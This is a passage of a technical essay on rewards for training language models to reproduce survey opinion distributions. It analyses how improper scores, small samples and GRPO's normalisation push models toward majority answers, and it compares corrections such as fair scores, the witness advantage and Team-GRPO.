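A reward for matching a particular group uses only that group's answers, so this problem can remain even with surveys as large as those in OpinionQA, which had between 2,524 and 10,221 respondents each, according to Santurkar and colleagues. Suh and colleagues list each group's share of one of these surveys, Pew's wave 82 from 2021, which had 2,596 respondents. Multiplying each share by 2,596 gives approximate group sizes.

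| Group | Share of survey | Respondents | Standard error if 36% agree | Views that total variation favours reporting as 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 66.1% | 1,716 | 1.2 points | below 0.04% |
| Republican | 29.1% | 755 | 1.7 points | below 0.09% |
| Black | 9.6% | 249 | 3.0 points | below 0.3% |
| Asian | 4.8% | 125 | 4.3 points | below 0.6% |
| Jewish | 2.0% | 52 | 6.7 points | below 1.3% |
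| Muslim | 0.7% | 18 | 11.3 points | below 3.8% |

For most of these groups, sampling alone causes negligible distortion on a question that divides opinion. But there are only 18 Muslim respondents. If 36% of Muslims hold an opinion, the median number of respondents who hold it is six, so under total variation a model would score better on average by reporting 33% than 36%. If 3% of Muslims hold an opinion, the model would score better by reporting that none do.

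Pew Research Center generally doesn't report results for groups with an effective sample size below 100, because their margin of error is usually more than ten points. The effective sample size is the number of interviews, reduced to allow for the precision lost through weighting. Four of the 22 groups that Suh and colleagues train on (Jews, Hindus, Muslims and atheists) had fewer than 100 respondents in wave 82 even before this reduction.

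Newer surveys are larger, but they still include too few people from small groups. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 12,574 people in May 2026, drawing 2,483 of them from three other organisations' panels. If 0.7% of a survey that size were Muslim, it would include about 88 Muslims.

A trainer can set a minimum number of respondents. Ma and colleagues use a question for a group only if at least 50 of the group's members answered it. This limits the sampling error but leaves out the groups that surveys already cover least. Ma and colleagues' results by religion have separate entries for Protestants, Catholics, Jews and atheists, among others, but none for Muslims, Hindus or Buddhists.

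With a proper reward, the trainer can keep the small groups. A histogram of 18 answers is a noisy target, but the noise doesn't favour any false report. The trainer can also reduce the noise by giving small samples less weight. This doesn't change the best report as long as the weight depends only on the number of respondents.

Small samples also make it harder to compare a model's accuracy across groups. A model that predicted the true shares exactly would still score worse on Muslims than on white respondents. Suh and colleagues allow for sampling error by resampling the respondents and measuring how far the new histograms are from the original. On OpinionQA, the average Wasserstein distance was 0.031, while their trained models were 0.094 to 0.106 from the survey. Sampling error is therefore too large to ignore, but it is not the main reason for the models' errors.

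They call 0.031 a lower bound, which isn't strictly correct for an improper distance. As the example with ten respondents shows, a false report can have a slightly smaller expected distance from the sample than the truth does. The difference should be tiny for most of their groups.

### A larger survey doesn't resolve the policy's own uncertainty

So far, the policy has assigned probability 1 to 36% of the group agreeing. In the running example, it assigns probability 0.6 to 20% agreement and 0.4 to 60%. The table shows how this changes the best report under total variation.

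| Respondents | Policy certain of 36% | Policy unsure between 20% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 40% | 30% |
| 100 | 36% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 36% | 21.2% |
| Whole group | 36% | 20% |

From ten respondents upward, a larger survey moves the uncertain policy's best report further from its mean belief. With a small sample, the results expected under the two possibilities overlap because of chance, and the median lies between them. With a large sample, the histogram will almost certainly be close to either 20% or 60%, so the policy does best by reporting a value near the more likely of the two. On questions like this, a developer who pays for more interviews to make total variation safe would make the incentive worse.

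Asymptotic propriety doesn't help because it assumes that the histogram approaches the distribution the policy believes in. Here the policy expects the histogram to approach either 20% or 60%, so the expected penalty for reporting 36% doesn't shrink to zero, however many people answer.

The proof of k-propriety covers this case because it doesn't assume that responses are independent. Under the policy's beliefs, each respondent has a 36% chance of agreeing, even though one "agree" raises the chance of another. A score divergence therefore favours reporting the mean belief whether the uncertainty comes from a small sample, ignorance about the group or both.

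The squared gap shows the two sources separately. In squared percentage points, the expected penalty for reporting r% is

1,920/k + 384 + (36 − r)².

The first term comes from sampling respondents, and surveying 100 people instead of ten reduces it from 192 to about 19. The 384 comes from the policy's uncertainty about the group, so it stays the same.

### The same problem during training

Machine-learning researchers came across this problem when they trained models by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss on a sample of data. In *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*, Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017) say that a divergence has unbiased sample gradients if the average adjustment based on samples equals the adjustment based on the true distribution. They prove that KL divergence has this property and Wasserstein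 distance doesn't.

With two options and one respondent per step, the Wasserstein loss is the gap between the reported share who agree and the respondent's answer, and its slope is the same however wide the gap. Each "agree" therefore pushes the reported share up by a fixed amount, and each "disagree" pushes it down by the same amount. If 36% of the group agrees, 64% of the pushes are downward, so the reported share falls to zero. With a squared penalty, each push is proportional to the gap, so the upward pushes grow as the reported share falls, and they balance the downward pushes at 36%.

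With k respondents per step, the Wasserstein pushes balance when the report equals the median of the sample share, which is also the report that total variation favours in the calculations above. Bellemare and colleagues also prove that no fixed sample size eliminates the gradient error in every case. Suppose 99% of a group agrees, each step uses 100 respondents, and the report is slightly above 99%. The true gradient pushes the report down with a force of 1, but the average sample gradient pushes it down with a force of only 0.27. The weaker push matters less here because the report is already within one point of the true share. For any fixed report that differs from the true share, the sample gradient approaches the true gradient as the sample grows.

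They propose the Cramér distance as a remedy and prove that its sample gradients are unbiased. For survey answers on a scale with equal steps, this distance is the divergence of the ranked probability score.

They tested the distances on a task structured like the one-respondent case. A neural network used 90 measurements of a song to predict a probability distribution over its year, from 1922 to 2011, and each song had only one correct year. Training on the Cramér distance gave the smallest errors, and training on the Wasserstein distance gave much larger ones.

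Impropriety can't fully explain this result, because a model trained on an improper loss should score well on that loss by misreporting. The network trained on Wasserstein distance also did worse on Wasserstein distance, measured on new songs in the same way as in training. More likely, gradients of constant size also make the loss hard to minimise, which is a separate reason to avoid it.

Bellemare and colleagues also applied their argument to image generators trained against a critic, a second network that learns to tell real images from generated ones. When asked to complete half of a face, a generator trained with Wasserstein distance produced nearly the same completion every time, while one trained with their method gave varied results. They suggest that biased gradients are the cause. But Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) showed in *Demystifying MMD GANs* that the generator's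 gradients are unbiased under both methods when the critic is fixed, and biased under both when the critic is learned from samples. The objection to Wasserstein distance still holds for surveys, where a trainer computes the distance directly from the histogram and needs no critic.

With survey histograms, the practical difference can be small. Suh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 90% of OpinionQA, once with forward KL and once with Wasserstein distance, and tested it on the rest. The two versions had similar Wasserstein distances from the survey, but the one trained on Wasserstein distance had a higher KL divergence. The similar Wasserstein distances suggest that the model gained little from the improper loss. They don't show that it reported its mean belief, because Wasserstein distance doesn't penalise a shift toward the median. The higher KL divergence could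 come from such a shift or from too little probability on rare answers, and the experiment doesn't show which.

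## Rewards for answers sampled one at a time

When the policy plays a respondent, each output is a single answer, so its report can only be measured as the share of each answer over many outputs. A small survey adds random variation to the target, and sampling answers adds random variation to the report. The variation in the report causes more trouble because the policy can reduce it by repeating the same answer, whereas it can't influence which people a survey reaches.

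### Matching a random respondent

Suppose the trainer gives one point whenever the policy's answer matches that of a randomly chosen respondent. In the running example, the mean belief is 36% agreement. If the policy says "agree" with probability r, its chance of a match is

0.36r + 0.64(1 − r) = 0.64 − 0.28r.

This falls linearly as r rises, so the best policy never answers "agree". That policy matches 64% of respondents, while one that answers "agree" 36% of the time matches 53.92%.

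Rewarding a sampled answer for matching the respondent's gives the same reward, on average, as the rule that made a weather forecaster exaggerate, in which the reward is the probability given to the actual outcome. This is because the chance of a match is the probability that the policy gave to the respondent's answer.

With more options, the chance of a match is still linear in the policy's probabilities, and it is highest when the policy always gives the most common answer. On the question about interest in politics, a policy that always gives Andorra's most common answer, "somewhat interested", matches 29.0% of respondents there. A policy that gives each answer exactly as often as Andorrans do matches 26.3%. The reward therefore favours portraying Andorrans as unanimous, even though doing so raises accuracy by less than three percentage points.

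Changing the points doesn't help, because no useful reward computed from one answer and one outcome can favour honest sampling, as Ferro (2014) explains in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*. Given the policy's belief, each possible answer has a fixed expected reward, so a mixture of answers can never beat the best single answer. Partial credit for near misses only changes which answer is best. For example, if the penalty is the number of steps on a scale between the sampled answer and the outcome, the best answer is the median of the distribution the policy believes. The one exception is when all the answers have the same expected reward, and then the reward doesn't favour any distribution over another.

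Rewarding each answer by its share in the survey doesn't avoid this. It uses the whole histogram, but an answer's share is its chance of matching a randomly chosen respondent, so the incentive is the same. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) tried this reward on World Values Survey data from 12 countries. The model, Qwen 3.5 9B, received a description of a respondent and gave one answer. The reward was that answer's share in the respondent's country, divided by the share of the most popular answer there.

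On questions it hadn't trained on, the model's accuracy rose from 38.4% to 47.5%, still below the 52.6% it would have reached by always giving each question's most popular answer. The standard deviation of its answers fell from 0.73 to 0.21 of the human level, and on the importance of family it gave every described person the same answer. Ziaei took the model's single most likely answer to each description, so the standard deviations measure variation between described people, not between repeated samples. Even so, the model gave different people the same answer much more often after training.

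Rewarding exact matches, with a penalty for the size of a miss, hardly changed the model, which had an accuracy of 38.6% and a spread of 0.70. Ziaei suggests that the reward had no stable direction because people with the same description answer differently. On average, though, it pushes the model toward the answer with the highest expected reward. Noise may have hidden this direction, since this run used batches an eighth the size of the other run's.

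Models also tend to concentrate their answers without any such training, so a reward that favours concentration would make an existing fault worse. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) describes an experiment that pooled the choices of 40 simulated people, each sampled separately. The pooled answers scored 0.685 on a measure of how concentrated the choices are on a few options, while the distribution that the same model stated directly scored 0.358.

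### Scoring a batch of answers

A trainer could also draw several answers from the model, make a histogram of them and compare it with the survey. With squared distance, sampling answers from the mean belief is then not the best policy, even though the mean belief was the best stated report however few people the survey reached.

Let πᵢ be the policy's probability of giving answer i, tᵢ the target's share, and G the number of answers in the sample batch. The share of answer i in the batch averages πᵢ and has variance πᵢ(1 − πᵢ)/G. Its expected squared gap from tᵢ is the squared gap at the average plus the variance:

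(πᵢ − tᵢ)² + πᵢ(1 − πᵢ)/G.

Because the probabilities add up to one, summing over the options gives

Σ(πᵢ − tᵢ)² + (1 − Σπᵢ²)/G.

The first term is the squared distance the trainer wants to reduce. The second term penalizes variety. Σπᵢ² is the chance that two independent answers from the policy are the same, so the second term is zero for a policy that always gives the same answer and largest for a policy that gives every answer equally often.

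With two options, the total is lowest when the probability of "agree" is (Gt − ½)/(G − 1), where t is the target share, or zero if that is negative. The table applies this to a target of 36%. The third column shows how much sampling honestly raises the expected penalty, and the last shows which views the policy with the lowest expected penalty never expresses.

| Answers in the batch | Best share of "agree" | Extra penalty for 36% | Views best left out |
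|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 9.3% | below 25% |
| 4 | 31.3% | 2.9% | below 12.5% |
| 8 | 34% | 1.2% | below 6.3% |
| 64 | 35.8% | 0.1% | below 0.8% |

With a single answer, the expression becomes a straight line in r again, and the policy never agrees.

The policy's uncertainty about whether 20% or 60% of the group agrees doesn't change the best shares, because it adds the same amount to the penalty whatever shares the policy produces. Sampling error in the survey also adds a fixed amount, so a trainer who finds the policy's answers too concentrated can't fix the problem by interviewing more people. Drawing more answers per question helps, but it takes more computation on every training step.

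The log score is worse here because any finite batch may leave out an answer that some respondents gave, which makes the forward KL from the survey to the batch's histogram infinite. If the survey includes both answers, the expected penalty is therefore infinite for every policy, including the honest one.

### Fair scores for weather ensembles

Weather forecasters faced this problem before language models existed. A forecasting centre runs its computer model several times from slightly different starting conditions, and the set of forecasts is called an ensemble. If three of ten runs produce rain, a simple approach is to score the ensemble as a 30% forecast.

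Ferro illustrates the danger with an ensemble of one and an event that has a 25% chance of happening. A forecast drawn from the correct distribution has an average Brier score of 3/8 (lower is better), while a forecast that always rules the event out averages 1/4. The score is best if each member predicts the event with probability 0% in an ensemble of two, 17% in an ensemble of four and 21% in an ensemble of eight. These numbers follow from the same formula as the table above.

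Fricker, Ferro and Stephenson (2013), in *Three recommendations for evaluating climate predictions*, proposed judging ensembles by fair scores. They note that when a forecaster is free to choose every member, no score can make random draws a better choice than a fixed set of values, because the forecaster can always work out which fixed set has the best expected score and issue that. Fair scores therefore assume that the forecaster must issue a random sample and can choose only the distribution it comes from. A score is fair if the forecaster then does best by choosing the distribution that matches their own belief.

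A policy that samples its answers one at a time can't coordinate them, because it produces each one without seeing the others. Training can therefore change only the distribution they come from.

To make the Brier score fair, the scorer subtracts an estimate of the variance that chance adds. If i of the m members predict the event, the score is the usual squared gap minus

i(m − i) / (m²(m − 1)).

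On average this equals the unwanted term, p(1 − p)/m, where p is the probability that a member predicts the event. Removing that term leaves the score of the underlying distribution.

With two members, the adjusted score gives a mixed pair no penalty, whatever the respondent answers. A unanimous pair gets a penalty of 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. For a policy that says "agree" with probability r and assigns probability 0.36 to a respondent agreeing, the expected penalty is 0.64r² + 0.36(1 − r)², which is lowest at r = 0.36.

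A mixed pair does as well as a correct unanimous one. Ferro shows more generally that no fair score for two outcomes penalizes a single dissenting member. If one did, a forecaster who thought an event very unlikely would do best by never predicting it.

The correction also works for ordered answers, because the ranked probability score is a sum of Brier scores, one for each point where the scale can be split in two. Without the correction, the continuous ranked probability score discourages extreme answers. Fricker and colleagues show that the best ensemble of m members then comes from the forecaster's belief with the lowest and highest 1/(2m) of the probability removed. With eight answers per question, a policy under the uncorrected reward would leave out one-sixteenth of the group at each end of the scale.

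*Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) finds a similar bias in the log score when forecasters fit a bell curve to the ensemble, and derives a correction. Without the correction, the score can rank a simple forecast with many members above a better forecast with few.

Fair scores have since been used as training losses for machine-learned weather models, according to *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026), which warns that the correction is valid only if the ensemble members are independent. The same condition applies to language models. If a trainer asks for 30 answers in one response, the answers aren't independent, because the model can balance the later ones against the earlier ones. The response is then closer to a stated distribution, which a trainer can score with an ordinary proper scoring rule.

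### A separate reward for each answer

GRPO can't learn from a score for the whole batch, even a fair one, because all the answers share that score, so every advantage is zero. Arabi and colleagues confirmed this in a ten-step trial, in which the gradient was zero at every step. Their solution, the witness advantage, splits the squared distance into a separate reward for each answer.

The derivation starts from the slope of the squared distance. As the policy's probability π(x) of answer x rises, the squared distance changes at a rate of 2(π(x) − t(x)). The gap π(x) − t(x) is the witness function, which gives the method its name. It is positive for answers the policy gives too often and negative for those it gives too rarely. Training should therefore give each answer a reward of minus this slope, 2(t(x) − π(x)).

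The trainer can't compute π(x) directly when the policy reasons before answering, so the method estimates it from the batch. For each answer, it takes the share of the *other* G − 1 answers that are the same, and sets

reward = 2 × (target share of this answer − its share among the other answers).

Suppose a batch of five has three "agree" and two "disagree", and the target is 36% "agree". For each "agree", two of the other four answers are also "agree", so the reward is 2(0.36 − 0.50) = −0.28. For each "disagree", one of the other four is also "disagree", so the reward is 2(0.64 − 0.25) = 0.78. The update makes "disagree" more likely.

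Leaving the answer itself out of the count matters because an answer always matches itself, so including it overstates how common the answer is by an amount that depends on the batch size. Arabi and colleagues show that including the answer also adds a push toward concentration to the average update. The penalty for a batch's histogram has the same push, with the same best shares of 22%, 31% and 34%. They point out that GAPO, an earlier method for making answers more varied, counts each answer in its own frequency.

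The majority-answer result doesn't apply to the witness advantage, because an answer's reward isn't fixed. The more often the policy answers "disagree", the lower the reward for each "disagree". The two answers have the same average reward only when the policy answers "agree" 36% of the time, and that average is zero.

This depends on how training uses the reward. GRPO makes an answer more likely if it did well given the rest of the batch, but doesn't account for how that answer lowers the reward of every matching answer. A method that directly raised the batch's average reward would settle at 43%, halfway between the target and an even split.

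Arabi and colleagues prove that the average update follows the gradient of the true squared distance for any batch of at least two answers. GRPO subtracts the batch average, which brings back a small bias toward concentration. With G answers in a batch, this shifts the best policy by at most 1/(G − 2) in total variation, or 0.016 with 64 answers.

Their proof assumes a known target, but it extends to an uncertain one. The reward is linear in the target's shares, so the expected reward depends only on the average target, and the policy should answer according to its mean belief. One respondent per question is enough. Each answer then scores 1 if it matches the respondent's and 0 if it doesn't, minus the share of the other sampled answers that are the same as it, and the reward is twice that score. Without the subtracted share, this would be equivalent to the reward that produces unanimous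 Andorrans.

The method also works with other kernels, although the experiments use only exact matches. On an ordered scale, the reward could be an answer's average similarity to the survey's answers minus its average similarity to the other answers in the batch.

### Two simpler rewards

Arabi and colleagues compared the witness advantage with two simpler rewards to test whether a simpler one would suffice. One splits 256 answers to a question into four subgroups of 64 so that training can use a score for a whole batch. Each answer's reward is the negative of the total variation distance between its subgroup's distribution and the target, and the trainer subtracts the average reward over the four subgroups.

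The signal is weak because every answer in a subgroup still gets the same credit, whether it was too common or too rare. It is also biased, because on average the update reduces the expected total variation distance between 64 sampled answers and the target, which isn't lowest when the policy matches the target. In the paper's example, one answer has a 90% share and 64 rare answers split the rest equally. Sampling from the target has an expected penalty of 0.1056, while always giving the common answer has a penalty of 0.1, so the reward favours dropping the rare answers, which make up a tenth of the distribution. With only two options, the policy minimises its expected penalty by never expressing a view held by less than 0.8% of the group, the same limit as for squared distance.

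The other simpler reward keeps only the sign of the witness advantage. An answer earns +1 if it is rarer among the other answers than in the target and −1 if it is more common. This follows the slope of total variation, and it works well unless an answer's target share is below 1/(G − 1), about 1.6% with 64 answers. If such an answer is absent from the other 63, its share there is below the target, and if it appears even once, its share is above the target. The sign therefore depends only on whether the answer appeared, not on its target share. An answer with a target share of 0.1% keeps earning a positive reward on average until the policy gives it about 1.1% of the time.

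For opinion surveys, using only the sign has another drawback, which these experiments couldn't show because their prompts state the target. In the running example, a policy that says "agree" between 20% and 60% of the time is above the target with probability 0.6 and below it with probability 0.4. With a large batch, most of the signs push the policy down, and it ends at the median, 20%, as it would with total variation. The reward must include the size of the gap to bring the policy back to 36%.

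### Results on stated distributions

Arabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that can usually describe a distribution but not sample from it. Before this training, when given a prompt about a coin that lands on heads with probability 0.005, the model gave heads a probability of 0.678. Afterward, it gave 0.041, still about eight times too high.

The main training set had 80 targets from five families, such as biased coins and Poisson distributions. Training drew 64 answers per prompt for 600 steps and took about one hour on one GPU. The error measure is excess total variation, which is total variation minus the error a perfect sampler would show with the same number of draws, so zero is ideal. The table gives medians, and its first two rows leave out the Zipf family.

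| | Untrained | Supervised training | Witness advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training targets | 0.477 | 0.053 | 0.101 |
| Same families, new parameters | 0.483 | 0.094 | 0.161 |
| New families | 0.589 | 0.406 | 0.376 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 58.4% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 51.2% | 28.1% | 52.8% |

Supervised training fits familiar distributions better but severely weakens the model's other abilities. Part of that loss comes from the settings, because the supervised run used a learning rate five times as high as the reinforcement learning runs and, unlike them, had no penalty for drifting from the original model. A supervised run with a lower learning rate and a drift penalty might lose less.

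Changing only how the model samples was less effective than the witness advantage, which removed 36% of the error on new families. Choosing the best temperature for each target removed 19%, even with knowledge of the answer. Untrained models of up to 8 billion parameters did no better than the small one.

The simpler rewards mostly behaved as the theory predicts. Outside the Zipf family, total variation on the training targets ended at 0.132 with the witness advantage and 0.151 with only its sign. With the subgroup score, it ended at 0.55, where the untrained model started. On Zipf distributions, which have many rare outcomes, it ended at 0.10 with the full witness advantage and 0.60 with only its sign.

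On new families, the subgroup score removed 25% to 31% of the error, depending on subgroup size, which is better than its bias would suggest. The witness advantage removed 34% to 39% in the same comparison, and the uncertainty intervals overlap. Batches of eight answers worked as well as batches of 128, so the bias from small batches was evidently minor compared with this model's other errors.

Some of the improvement on new families may occur without the model using the stated probabilities. A model trained on a single distribution removed 33% of the error on new families, as much as one trained on fifteen families. But most of its gain came from two of the five new families, only one of which resembles its training target. It got worse on two others, and its answers depended little on the parameter in the prompt.

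Arabi and colleagues trained the model on 800 opinion-survey prompts from GlobalOpinionQA and 800 prompts about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Each prompt listed the options with their probabilities and asked the model to draw one. The test used new survey questions, new urns and a new task about the book preferences of demographic groups. An "implicit" version of the survey and urn prompts left out the probabilities, so the model had to infer them from the respondent's country or the balls in the urn.

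| Test | Untrained | Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urns | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| GlobalOpinionQA | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Book preferences | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Implicit version | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

These gains are large and were consistent over three training runs, though the model's MMLU score fell by 2.1 points. Training with the subgroup score failed on the same tasks, and the run stopped at step 77 of 600 because fewer than half of the model's outputs were still valid answers.

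In the first three rows, the prompt states the answer shares, so the model needs no belief about the group. These results show that rewarding single answers can teach a model to sample from a given distribution, which it must be able to do before it can sample honestly from a belief. Ma and colleagues use a related reward, based on gaps between answer frequencies, with prompts that give only the group's demographics.

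The implicit version, in which the prompt leaves out the probabilities, tests belief more directly. Training on stated probabilities still cut the error in this version by 56% to 69%, which suggests that the model already had usable information about the answer shares and had been sampling from it badly. But this result combines survey questions with urn questions, where the model can work out the shares by counting balls, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from what the model knew about a country's opinions.

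## How the training algorithm can change the incentive

The calculations so far assume that training moves the policy toward whatever earns the highest expected reward. GRPO doesn't always do this, because it uses each output's advantage instead of its reward. Even when the reward is strictly proper, dividing by the standard deviation of the batch's rewards can train a model that states percentages to report falsely, and subtracting the batch's average reward can do the same to a model that answers as a respondent.

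### Dividing by the standard deviation

Suppose the policy states percentages, and the trainer scores each batch of reports by their squared distance from one respondent's answer. The policy's mean belief is 36%, but half of its reports are 31% and half are 41%. Both values are 5 points from the mean belief, so a proper reward should favour neither.

If the respondent agrees, 41% scores 0.128 more than 31%. If the respondent disagrees, 41% scores 0.072 less. The first case has a probability of 0.36 and the second 0.64, and 0.36 × 0.128 equals 0.64 × 0.072, so 41% and 31% have the same expected score.

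The gains and losses cancel only because the two reports' rewards differ more after the less likely answer, and dividing by the standard deviation removes that imbalance. All reports in a batch are scored against the same respondent's answer, so the standard deviation of their rewards is 0.064 after an "agree" and 0.036 after a "disagree". After the division, 41% is ahead of 31% by two units if the answer is "agree" and behind by two units if it is "disagree". "Disagree" is more common, so training shifts the policy toward 31%.

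The same thing happens wherever the reports are, as long as they are close together. Every respondent pushes them equally hard, as with Wasserstein distance and one respondent per step, so the reports end at 0%. The log score doesn't prevent this, because with two options the division makes the pushes equal under any smooth proper rule.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025) demonstrated this with the log score in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. They simulated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own random rate of "yes", and trained a minimal model to state a probability between 1% and 99% for each category. With the division, the model stated 1% for every category with a rate below one-half and 99% for every category with a rate above it. Without the division, its probabilities matched the true rates.

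They measured calibration error by sorting the predictions into ten bins and averaging the gap between the predicted probability and the observed frequency. The error was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. If the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model that only ever states 1% or 99% should have an error of about 0.24, so the collapse to extreme predictions was practically complete.

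In a second experiment, on real data, the language model Qwen3-4B predicted whether turning down a particular gene would strongly affect a particular pattern of activity in a cell. The calibration error on new genes was 0.292 when GRPO divided by the standard deviation and 0.036 when it didn't. Two other algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation had similarly low errors, 0.040 and 0.038. For GRPO with the division, Bereket and Leskovec used a late checkpoint to see where training led, although the validation reward had started falling early. A developer who stopped at the best validation reward would have seen less miscalibration.

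The distortion didn't show up in accuracy. When any prediction above 50% counted as a "yes", every algorithm was right on about 75% of the simulated questions and 67% or 68% of the gene questions. Pushing a prediction from 36% down to 1% doesn't affect this measure, because both are below 50%.

A trainer with a full survey can score reports against the histogram instead of one respondent's answer. If the policy can tell which histogram belongs to a question, the division is harmless because it only changes the size of the update. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division on similar grounds, showing that for questions with a fixed correct answer, it works as a step size that adapts to each question.

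The division still causes a problem when the policy is unsure about the histogram. In the running example, squared distance holds the reports at 36% because a survey showing 60% agreement, though less likely, pushes them harder than one showing 20%. The division makes the two pushes equally strong. Since 20% is more likely, the reports then drift down to about 20%, the median. The algorithm thus recreates the incentive of total variation, which a trainer may have chosen squared distance to avoid.

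### The tilted target

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, worked out what the division does with any number of options. They train language models to forecast events such as elections by searching the news and stating a probability for each outcome. Let pₖ be the probability of outcome k given what the model has read, and let σₖ be the standard deviation of the reward across the model's possible reports if k happens. For a large batch, they prove that the update with the division is the one that a proper reward would give if the probability of k were

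(pₖ / (σₖ + ε)) ÷ Σⱼ (pⱼ / (σⱼ + ε)).

Here ε is a small constant, one-millionth in the paper's experiments, that prevents division by zero. The formula returns the original probabilities only if the reward has the same standard deviation under every outcome.

In the example with reports of 31% and 41%, "agree" has a weight of 0.36/0.064 = 5.6 and "disagree" has a weight of 0.64/0.036 = 17.8, so the tilted target is 24% agreement. Once the reports centre on 24%, the target drops to 15%, and it keeps dropping as the reports move towards it.

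With more than two outcomes, the division can cause either overconfidence or underconfidence. Suppose the true probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%. If the standard deviations are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the tilted target is 62.5%, 25% and 12.5%, which is too sharp. If they are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the target is 38%, 31% and 31%, which is too flat. Ye and colleagues prove that the target is never flatter than the true distribution if more likely outcomes have smaller standard deviations.

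Subtracting the batch's average reward has no such effect on stated probabilities. With G outputs in a batch, it multiplies the average update by 1 − 1/G, which makes the update slightly smaller but doesn't change its direction.

To test the division, Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, with and without it, using the Brier score and the log score as rewards in separate runs. The table gives Brier scores on 797 forecasting tasks, each attempted four times. Lower scores are better, and the untrained model scored 0.731.

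| Reward in training | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Log score | 0.779 | 0.687 |

Training on a proper score with the division left the model worse at forecasting than before. The log-score comparison is cleaner than the Brier comparison, in which 121 of the 3,188 forecasts made after training with the division were invalid and received the worst possible score, against three without it. The difference in invalid forecasts accounts for about half the gap in Brier scores. Among valid forecasts, the models trained with the division were too confident, but their accuracy didn't differ significantly from that of the models trained without it.

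The theorem assumes that every output in a batch is based on the same information. These models ran a separate search for each output, so the experiment goes somewhat beyond what the theorem covers. A model that answers survey questions from memory fits the assumption better.

### Subtracting the batch average

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) concludes that the division changes GRPO's objective and the subtraction doesn't. That is right when each output's reward depends only on that output, as when the model states percentages. When the policy plays a respondent, a reward for matching the group's distribution has to depend on the other answers in the batch, so the subtraction changes the objective too.

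Gao and colleagues give each answer a reward of twice its target share, minus the share of the other answers in the batch that match it. The expected average reward for a batch is then a constant minus the squared distance between the policy and the target. An algorithm that raised this average would therefore train the policy to match the target.

The smallest batch shows why GRPO doesn't. Suppose the target is 36% agreement and each batch has two answers.

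| Batch | Reward for "agree" | Reward for "disagree" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agree | −0.28 | | −0.28 |
| One of each | 0.72 | 1.28 | 1.00 |
| Both disagree | | 0.28 | 0.28 |

A mixed batch has by far the highest average reward, but GRPO doesn't reinforce variety because it compares answers only within a batch. When both answers are the same, they have the same reward and their advantages are zero. When the answers differ, "disagree" has an advantage of +0.28 and "agree" has −0.28. Every update that changes the policy therefore makes "disagree" more likely, until the policy never answers "agree".

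With larger batches, the calculation needs the two effects that each answer has on the batch's rewards. Let t be an answer's target share and π the policy's probability of giving it. The answer's own expected reward is 2t − π. It also lowers the reward of every matching answer, which costs the others π in total. If an algorithm gives this second effect a weight of α, the strength with which it reinforces the answer is

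2t − π − απ = 2t − (1 + α)π.

To raise the batch's average, the algorithm has to count the harm to the others in full, so α should be 1. An algorithm that doesn't subtract a batch average ignores the harm, so α is 0. GRPO measures each answer against the others, so an answer that lowers their rewards looks better by comparison. With G answers in a batch, its α is −1/(G − 1). (The witness advantage subtracts the matching share twice, which builds the second effect into the reward.)

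Gao and colleagues compare this to a tournament, in which a player gains as much from a rival's loss as from their own success. An answer that adds variety raises the other answers' rewards, which lowers its own advantage under GRPO.

Training settles when both answers have the same strength. With two options, this happens at

π = ½ + 2(t − ½)/(1 + α),

or at zero if the result is negative. The table applies this formula to a target of 36%. As with the witness advantage, the same results hold for a policy that is unsure of the target and has a mean belief of 36%.

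| Answers in the batch | GRPO | No batch average | Full weight (α = 1) | Views GRPO eliminates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 22% | 36% | below 50% |
| 4 | 8% | 22% | 36% | below 33.3% |
| 8 | 17.3% | 22% | 36% | below 28.6% |
| 64 | 21.5% | 22% | 36% | below 25.4% |

Larger batches bring GRPO closer to 22%, not to 36%. A policy trained this way would never express a view held by a quarter of the group, however many answers the trainer draws.

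An answer changes the other answers' rewards, so it also changes the average that GRPO subtracts from its own reward. This is easy to overlook. According to Gao and colleagues, the paper that introduced GAPO argued that subtracting the average is safe because the reward formula doesn't contain the model's parameters.

### Team-GRPO

Gao and colleagues' correction, Team-GRPO, credits each answer with the difference it makes to the batch's average reward. The trainer computes the average with and without the answer, then multiplies the difference by the number of answers. This sets α to 1 and requires no extra outputs from the model. With only two answers, removing one leaves nothing to compare the other with, so the trainer estimates the missing quantity from the remaining answer and from other questions.

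For this reward, a trainer can get the same result from ordinary GRPO by subtracting a larger multiple of the matching share. If GRPO compares G answers, the multiplier is 2(G − 1)/(G − 2), which is 3 for four answers and 7/3 for eight. No multiplier works with two answers, because the matching share cancels when GRPO compares them.

They tested the theory on GlobalOpinionQA with Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model that answered in the role of a respondent. They removed responses such as "don't know" from the targets, trained on 32,372 question-country pairs, and tested on 1,154 pairs from 510 new questions. Every run used 256 answers per step for 200 steps. The table gives the squared distance from the survey on the new questions, where the untrained model scored 0.197.

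| Method | 2 answers per batch | 4 answers | 8 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| GRPO with division by the standard deviation | 0.508 | 0.207 | not run |
| No batch average | 0.131 | not run | not run |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

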